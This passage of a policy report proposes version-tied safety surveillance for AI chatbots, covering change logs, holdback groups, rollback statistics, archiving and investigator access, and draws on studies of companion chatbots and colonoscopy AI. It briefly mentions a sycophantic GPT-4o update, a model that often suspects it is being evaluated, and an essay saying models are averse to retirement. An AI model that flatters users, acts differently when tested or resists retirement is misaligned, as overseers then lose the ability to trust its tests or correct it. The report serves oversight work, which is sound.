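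The estimated effect through this route was small. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with a decrease of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may instead have withdrawn from others and then used chatbots more. Heavier users and people with higher initial well-being were also less likely to return, although the researchers adjusted for measured differences of this kind.

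Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Character.AI may have changed during their study. They had no access to its model updates or moderation policies, so they could not identify or account for any changes. The first surveys ran from September 2024 to September 2025, so participants' histories covered different dates. With a dated list of updates, the researchers could have checked whether people exposed to different versions had different outcomes.

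### AI and doctors' skills in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. A doctor who relies on it might become worse at finding them without help, a process called deskilling.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it (adjusted odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

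The study's timing is also a serious problem. It ran from September 2021 to March 2022, and the centres began using AI routinely in late 2021, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. Different patients or seasonal changes could therefore explain some of the decline. Venet Osmani, an expert in clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* does not give the software version when describing the study, so readers can't tell from it whether the software changed.

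A longer Norwegian trial did name the software version it used, which was version 2 of a system called GI Genius. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Using one named version removes most of the uncertainty about which software the doctors used, though it could have received minor updates under the same version number.

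The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after versus before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a decline as large as the Polish one, but the studies measured different things because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

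Every doctor in the Norwegian trial completed the three phases in the same order. For the inexperienced doctors, the final phase came on average 17 months after the first. They may have improved with practice during that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill from using AI. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unassisted detection after doctors began using AI, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that practice could have hidden a loss of skill in that study too.

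### Does the version matter?

Long-term harms may come from features that nearly all chatbots share. Chatbots are always available, respond warmly, and take up time that people could spend with others. Folk and Dunn suggest that constant availability attracts people to AI companions, and that easy conversations with them may replace more rewarding ones with people. If so, switching models would make little difference to the harm, and total chatbot use would be the right exposure to measure.

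Evidence from Character.AI fits this view, since chatbot use was associated with less time spent with other people. The MIT and OpenAI trial also found no significant difference between a neutral voice and an engaging one, but 28 days may be too short for one to develop. The trial had about 327 people in each mode, so without adjusting for starting scores, it would often have missed differences smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. Pedersen and colleagues cite research that found only minor differences between companies' detection software for colonoscopy.

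There is also evidence that a model's traits matter. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update too soon to measure its long-term effects, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a direct test. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, then randomly assigned people to different strengths of this trait over 20 sessions. They report that the effects depended on both the strength of the trait and the amount of exposure. The experiment was too short to show the effects of years of use.

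A longer trial could test both explanations by randomly assigning people to an old or a new version, with memory turned on or off. If the harm comes from features that stay the same across versions, turning memory off might reduce it in both, and the choice of version would make little difference. If the harm comes from a version's own traits, the two versions should produce different results even when both have memory.

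Finding no difference would support the first view only if the trial was large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with a two-sided 5% test, the trial would need about 1,570 people on each version at the end. If only 37% of participants returned after a year, as in the Character.AI study, it would have to start with about 4,200 per version. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations would require about 39,000 per version at the end.

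The team should compare everyone according to the version it assigned them, without holding hours of use constant, and report hours as a separate result. Suppose a new version is so engaging that people use it 20% longer, and the extra time makes them lonelier. Comparing people with equal hours would suggest that the version had no effect on loneliness, even though it caused the extra use.

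## Setting up surveillance tied to fixed versions

A trial that compares an old version with a new one works only if the provider keeps the old one running and knows who used it. Version-pinned surveillance extends this tracking to routine monitoring by linking every exposure, harm report and test to a fixed, identified version. The table gives one possible procedure. The order of its steps matters because a company cannot count the use of a version that has no identifier.

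| Step | Who acts | What they record | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed identifiers | Model provider; app developer for its own prompts and tools | Every configuration and the parts in it | Replies change while the identifier stays the same |
| 2. Change log | Model provider and app developer | Time, component, old and new identifiers, share of users affected | A test detects a change that has no entry |
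| 3. Exposure counts | Model provider and app developer | Users, conversations and user-time by version, type of use and user group | The versions' counts don't add up to the service's total |
| 4. Staggered rollout | Release team | Each person's random group and the date of every switch | The groups already differed before the update, or many people changed groups |
| 5. Fixed tests | Safety team that doesn't report to the developers | Scores and complete replies for every version | Scores improve but injuries don't fall |
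| 6. Retention | Model provider and app developer | Contents of the archive and the results of restarting it | The restarted system gives different replies |
| 7. Investigator access | Independent body decides; provider runs the old version | Requests, decisions and waiting times | Requests go unanswered, or the old version won't run |
| 8. Rollback | A named safety lead | Written criteria, the date the data met them, and the decision | The deadline passes without a decision |

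### Identifiers and the change log

Each configuration needs its own identifier because developers can release the same weights with different safeguards, and a single injury rate for those weights would combine separate products. For example, Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 share one model, but Fable has extra safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

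Replicate comes closest to a working register. When a model's author retrains it, fixes a bug or updates software it depends on, Replicate publishes the result as a new version with its own content hash, and people can keep using the older versions. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other 15 companies they studied.

Among developers of closed models, Anthropic makes a fairly strong promise. From the 4.6 generation onwards, each model name refers to one snapshot, and the company says it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing name. Yet it has revised Fable 5's safeguards without changing the name, so "configuration" apparently excludes the classifiers, which a surveillance register would have to include.

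Providers often want to keep system prompts secret, and a register can allow for that. The provider adds a string of random characters to the prompt and publishes only a hash of the combined text. The random characters prevent outsiders from confirming a guess at the prompt by hashing it. If an investigator later receives the prompt and the characters, they can hash them and check that the result matches the published hash, which shows that the provider registered that same text.

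A hash cannot show which configuration a closed provider's server ran. To check that, an auditor with access to the servers would have to compare the running files with the register. Outsiders could keep running tests to detect changes.

The changelog needs to be as detailed as the register. Only two of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored publish a changelog that software can read. Of the seven with a chatbot, only Mistral includes the chatbot's updates in its changelog for developers. Abraham and Bucknall suggest measuring such gaps over time, for example as the share of deployed versions with no changelog entry or of retired versions with no deprecation notice.

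The log should also include redirected requests. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 1 December 2026 as the day Google starts sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Counting use and repeating tests

App developers can already collect some exposure counts. Anthropic lets its API customers export usage by model and by API key, the code that identifies an app to the API. A developer that used one key for its adult service and another for its service for teenagers could count each group's usage separately. The export does not break down usage by purpose, so the developer would itself have to label which conversations are about health, companionship or work.

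The counts should include older models that still answer some requests. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, requests that Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards flag as risky go to an older, less powerful model. That model could therefore be answering many of the most dangerous questions long after most users have switched to a newer one.

Measures of user-time also need to account for interruptions in access. Xataka reports that Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026 to comply with US export controls. An analyst who counted those weeks as user-time would overestimate exposure and make both models look safer than they were.

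The safety team should run the same tests on every version, save the complete replies and keep some of the tests secret. Even secret tests can give misleading results if the model suspects it is being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5.5 often does, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. To check whether this suspicion affects the results, the team can also test with real conversations, after removing personal details, and compare the results with those from the written tests.

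### Stored weights are only part of a version

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) sets out the company's original promise, made on 4 November 2025, to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to do the same from then on for models with significant internal use. Anthropic also promised that when it deprecates a model, it will write a report that includes an interview with the model about its development and use. It did not promise to keep system prompts, classifiers or the software that runs the models.

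A model's weights are the easiest part to keep, because a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To run the model as its users knew it, the provider also needs the original numerical precision, serving software, system prompts, classifiers, routing rules and settings, and the search results behind any reply that drew a serious complaint. The faults that degraded Claude's replies in August 2025 were in the systems that ran the models, so an investigator with only the saved weights could not have reproduced them.

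The provider can test the archive before an investigator needs it by saving several thousand of the model's replies shortly before retirement, restarting the archived system once a year, and using a two-sample test to compare the new replies with the saved ones. A difference would mean that something is missing or that newer hardware has changed the results. An archive of a model with dangerous capabilities is also worth stealing, so it needs the same security as the models in service.

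App developers can lose their own part of the configuration. OpenAI has scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts and its Evals tools for testing models to shut down on 30 November 2026. Developers who keep their old prompts and tests only there have to copy them before that date. When OpenAI shuts down a model, the fine-tuned models based on it shut down too.

### Access after retirement

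Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the model remains available to paying users of the Claude app. Other people can request access through the API, which the company says it intends to grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 largely because users and researchers valued its character. It made no such commitment for other models, and an investigator might need one that was less popular.

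The other options are also unreliable. OpenAI may offer dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, but the offer goes through its sales team, so a university or coroner might not be able to afford it. A cloud company may keep a model longer than its developer does. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. But the model on Bedrock may be configured differently from the one in a harm report.

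Investigators can't assume that a provider will cooperate. The UK's AI Security Institute usually tests leading models before release, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that it did not get access to Mythos 5.1. The institute's director wrote that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States. ITPro also relays an unconfirmed report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold later models until US authorities had tested them. If a government institute can lose access to a new model, access to retired ones probably needs to be guaranteed by law or contract.

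Under such an agreement, an independent body could approve investigators, and the provider could run the archived version for them on its own servers, so they would never receive the weights. Abraham and Bucknall suggest conditions for protecting outside testers from legal action, such as disclosing their methods, having no commercial purpose and notifying the provider. The same conditions could apply to these investigators.

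### A plan for a health-advice chatbot

Companies already release some models in stages, but they select who gets access first. For example, Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers. These workers may use it so differently from the public that comparing injuries between the two groups would reveal little about the model. For a fair comparison, the provider has to choose at random who gets the model first and follow both groups over the same dates.

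Suppose a health-advice chatbot has two million users and its provider updates it every three months. At each update, the provider keeps a randomly chosen 5% of users, the holdback group, on the previous version for 12 weeks. The harm being monitored is hospital treatment for poisoning or a medication error, which occurs at a rate of 1 case per 1,000 user-years on the previous version. The provider asks all users the same question through the app every month and learns of every case. All of these details are invented.

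If both versions are equally risky, about 5% of all cases should occur in the holdback group. If the update doubles the risk, the group's share falls to 1/(1 + 19 × 2), or 2.6%, because the new version has 19 times as many users. The team tests whether the share is too low to be due to chance, which does not require a background rate.

For a rate ratio R, a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the number of cases needed in the holdback group is approximately:

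m = [(0.842 + 1.645√(0.0475(1 + 19R))) / (0.95(R − 1))]²

The group has 100,000 people, so it should have about 1.9 cases a week. That gives the length of overlap needed between the two versions:

| True rate ratio | Cases needed in a 5% group | Overlap with a 5% group | Overlap with a 10% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35 | 18 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 11 | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 4 | 2 weeks | 1 week |

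The planned 12 weeks are enough to detect a doubled rate but probably not a 50% increase. To detect the smaller increase, the provider could keep 10% of users on the old version instead of 5%. It could also keep the 5% group on the old version after the next update, although it would then be comparing that version with a mixture of two newer ones. If only one case in five were identified, every overlap in the table would need to be five times as long.

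The team reviews the data after 2, 6 and 12 weeks. To keep the total false-alarm rate below 5%, it divides that 5% equally among the three reviews and rolls back the update only if a p-value is below 1.7%. At the last review, this rule has about a 95% chance of detecting a doubled rate and about a 40% chance of detecting a 50% increase. The next table shows cumulative counts for one invented update.

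| Review | Cases expected if the risk is unchanged (holdback, new) | Cases observed (holdback, new) | Rate ratio | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 4, 73 | 4, 85 | 1.1 | 54% | Continue |
| Week 6 | 12, 219 | 11, 330 | 1.6 | 8% | Continue, but read the conversations behind the cases and repeat the fixed tests |
| Week 12 | 23, 438 | 20, 680 | 1.8 | 0.4% | Roll back |

By week 12, the update has caused roughly 300 cases beyond the 380 its users would have had at the holdback group's rate. This estimate is imprecise because the holdback group had only 20 cases.

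The provider can limit such damage by starting with the proportions reversed. For the first two weeks, 5% of users get the new version and everyone else keeps the old one. If the update triples the risk, those 100,000 people will have about 12 cases instead of 4, and a test at the 5% significance level has about an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Giving the update to 95% of users straight away would provide about the same chance of detection but cause about 146 extra cases in those two weeks instead of 8. If the provider includes this stage, it has to divide the false-alarm allowance among four reviews.

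If no review gives a signal, the holdback group moves to the current version after week 12. The provider draws a new group for the next update, so the same people are not always on the older version.

After some events, the provider should roll back the model without waiting for the statistics. The written criteria could include a failure rate above the agreed margin in the fixed tests, or a single death after dangerous advice, if investigators can reproduce the advice in replays. The safety lead should have a deadline, such as 24 hours, and the authority to act without the product team's approval. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o in April 2025, so the provider must keep the old version ready to run and should practise the switch beforehand.

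After a provider rolls back to an older version, notes that the faulty version saved in users' stored memories will still influence the older one unless the provider deletes them. The older version may also have a security hole that the update closed, so the provider should maintain a copy of it with urgent fixes added and give that copy its own identifier.

### Withholding an update from some users

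A holdback group denies some people an update that may be safer. In the example, the group would have about 23 cases over 12 weeks. If the new version halves the risk, giving it to the group would have prevented about 12 of those cases. If the new version doubles the risk, it would cause about 37 extra cases a week among its 1.9 million users, and without a comparison group the provider might not notice for months.

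This trade-off is acceptable only while the provider is unsure which version is safer. When an update fixes a known danger, such as advice to take a fatal dose, everyone should get the fix. The provider can withhold the rest of the update from the holdback group, as long as it logs the fix as a change to both versions. The reviews also have to look for evidence that either version is safer, so that the holdback group moves to the new version early if that version proves safer.

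Consent is a harder problem because this comparison measures injuries, unlike most of the product comparisons that companies routinely run without asking each user. The provider of a health chatbot should at least tell users that it releases updates to random groups, and let them leave the holdback group. Analysts should still count anyone who leaves as part of their assigned group, because the people who leave may be the ones having problems. If many leave, the comparison will underestimate the difference between the versions.

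People who receive an update are also part of an experiment, because its risks are unknown. A provider that releases it to everyone at once exposes more people to those risks and learns less about them than one that keeps a holdback group on the old version. That is a reason to accept holdback groups for adults. Children and people in crisis need stronger protection, and an ethics committee should decide whether to include them.

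### Should providers have to keep old versions?

Supporters of pinned versions want every model to remain available for a minimum period. App developers could then finish testing a replacement before they lost the old model, and investigators could replay reported conversations. There is a precedent in software. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026) reports that since July 2026 the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, has required at least twelve months between the deprecation of a feature and its removal. The one-year dates on Anthropic's retirement list have a similar effect, although the company calls them tentative.

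Opponents would monitor the service as a whole and let providers replace versions when they like. They have several good arguments.

Old versions may be less safe, and a minimum availability period could force a provider to keep offering one with a known fault. Supporters can reply that only investigators need access to a faulty version, so the provider could withdraw it from the public immediately and keep an archived copy for replays. This would be enough for surveillance, but it would not help an app developer who needs more time to test a replacement.

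Old versions also take up computing capacity. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* questions this, arguing that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users and that running a model once a month would take negligible computing power. The commenter concedes that costs would be higher if the necessary software were hard to reinstall.

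Both can be right, because they describe different kinds of access. A large model occupies many processors whenever it is ready to answer, even if only one person is using it. The provider could avoid most of that processor time by loading each archived version for only a few scheduled days a year. Holdback groups use more, since two versions must be ready at all times, but they don't double the total computing, because the number of requests stays the same.

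Another objection is that pinning delays fixes. Supporters would exempt urgent fixes, just as OpenAI allows itself to shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. An exemption this broad could cover almost any update a provider wanted to release quickly. Abuse would be easier to detect if the provider had to publish its reason within a few days and run the full tests afterwards.

The opponents' most interesting argument is that fast replacement limits the time people spend with a bad version, but more frequent updates can also introduce more faults. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault and that the next update always removes it. With four updates a year, users spend an average of 4 × 0.05 × 13 = 2.6 weeks a year on a faulty version. With one update a year, the average is 0.05 × 52 = 2.6 weeks. The averages are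 the same because there are four times as many faults, each lasting a quarter as long.

If the provider uses monitoring to find every fault after six weeks and rolls back the update that caused it, the averages fall to 1.2 weeks with quarterly updates and 0.3 weeks with annual ones. The calculation leaves out updates that make a model safer, which are the best reason to update often. It also assumes that the next update removes the fault. If the fault is in the base model that all the versions share, a new version restarts the count of weeks but still has the fault.

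Monitoring the whole service still suits some harms that build up over years, and it is compatible with recording versions because analysts can add the separate counts together at any time. They can't divide a total by version once the logs are gone, so the case for always recording the version is much stronger than the case for keeping every version on sale.

Others oppose retirement out of concern for the models themselves. Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many models are averse to being retired. This is a reason to preserve models, but it doesn't affect how to monitor injuries.

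### Open-weight models

When anyone can download a model's weights, it is easy to retain a version and give investigators access to it, because they can run the same files years later. Most of the other steps are harder, because nobody knows how many people use the model, and nobody can assign users to groups or make them go back to an earlier version.

Hashes can at least identify the files. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, runs a service that takes the hash of a downloaded file and returns the model version it belongs to. Software can check up to 100 files at a time. A fine-tuned or quantized copy has a new hash, and the service leaves any hash it does not recognise out of its results. An investigator could then tell that the file differs from the registered ones, but not what it came from.

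Whoever runs the model for other people has to carry out the duties. A company that builds a health chatbot on open weights controls its own system prompt, classifiers and release dates, so it can follow all eight steps. For people who run a model at home, the realistic options are to publish warnings that name the affected hashes and ask download sites to display them.

### A minimum for each level of risk

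Applying all eight steps to every product would waste effort on tools that can do little harm. The table proposes a minimum for each level of risk, and each level also includes the requirements listed above it. No law sets these levels, and the time limits are matters of judgement. Five years of retention would cover the median time to a first safety event for new US medicines, which was 4.2 years.

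| Risk | Example | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A tool that rewrites office emails | Configuration identifiers saved with every reply, and a dated change log |
| Medium | A general-purpose chatbot | Exposure counts for each version, fixed tests on every update, a previous version ready for rollback, and the complete configuration kept for five years |
| High | A health-advice chatbot or a companion app for teenagers | A random holdback group where ethics review allows it, written rollback criteria, investigator access within ten working days, and six months of continued access for app developers, except when a version is dangerous |

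The level of surveillance should depend on how people use the product, not on the size of the company or how much computing went into the model. A small company that sells health advice would be at the highest level even if it had written only a system prompt. It couldn't meet the requirements alone, because the model's provider holds the weights, the classifiers and part of the logs. It would have to secure access to them by contract before launch.
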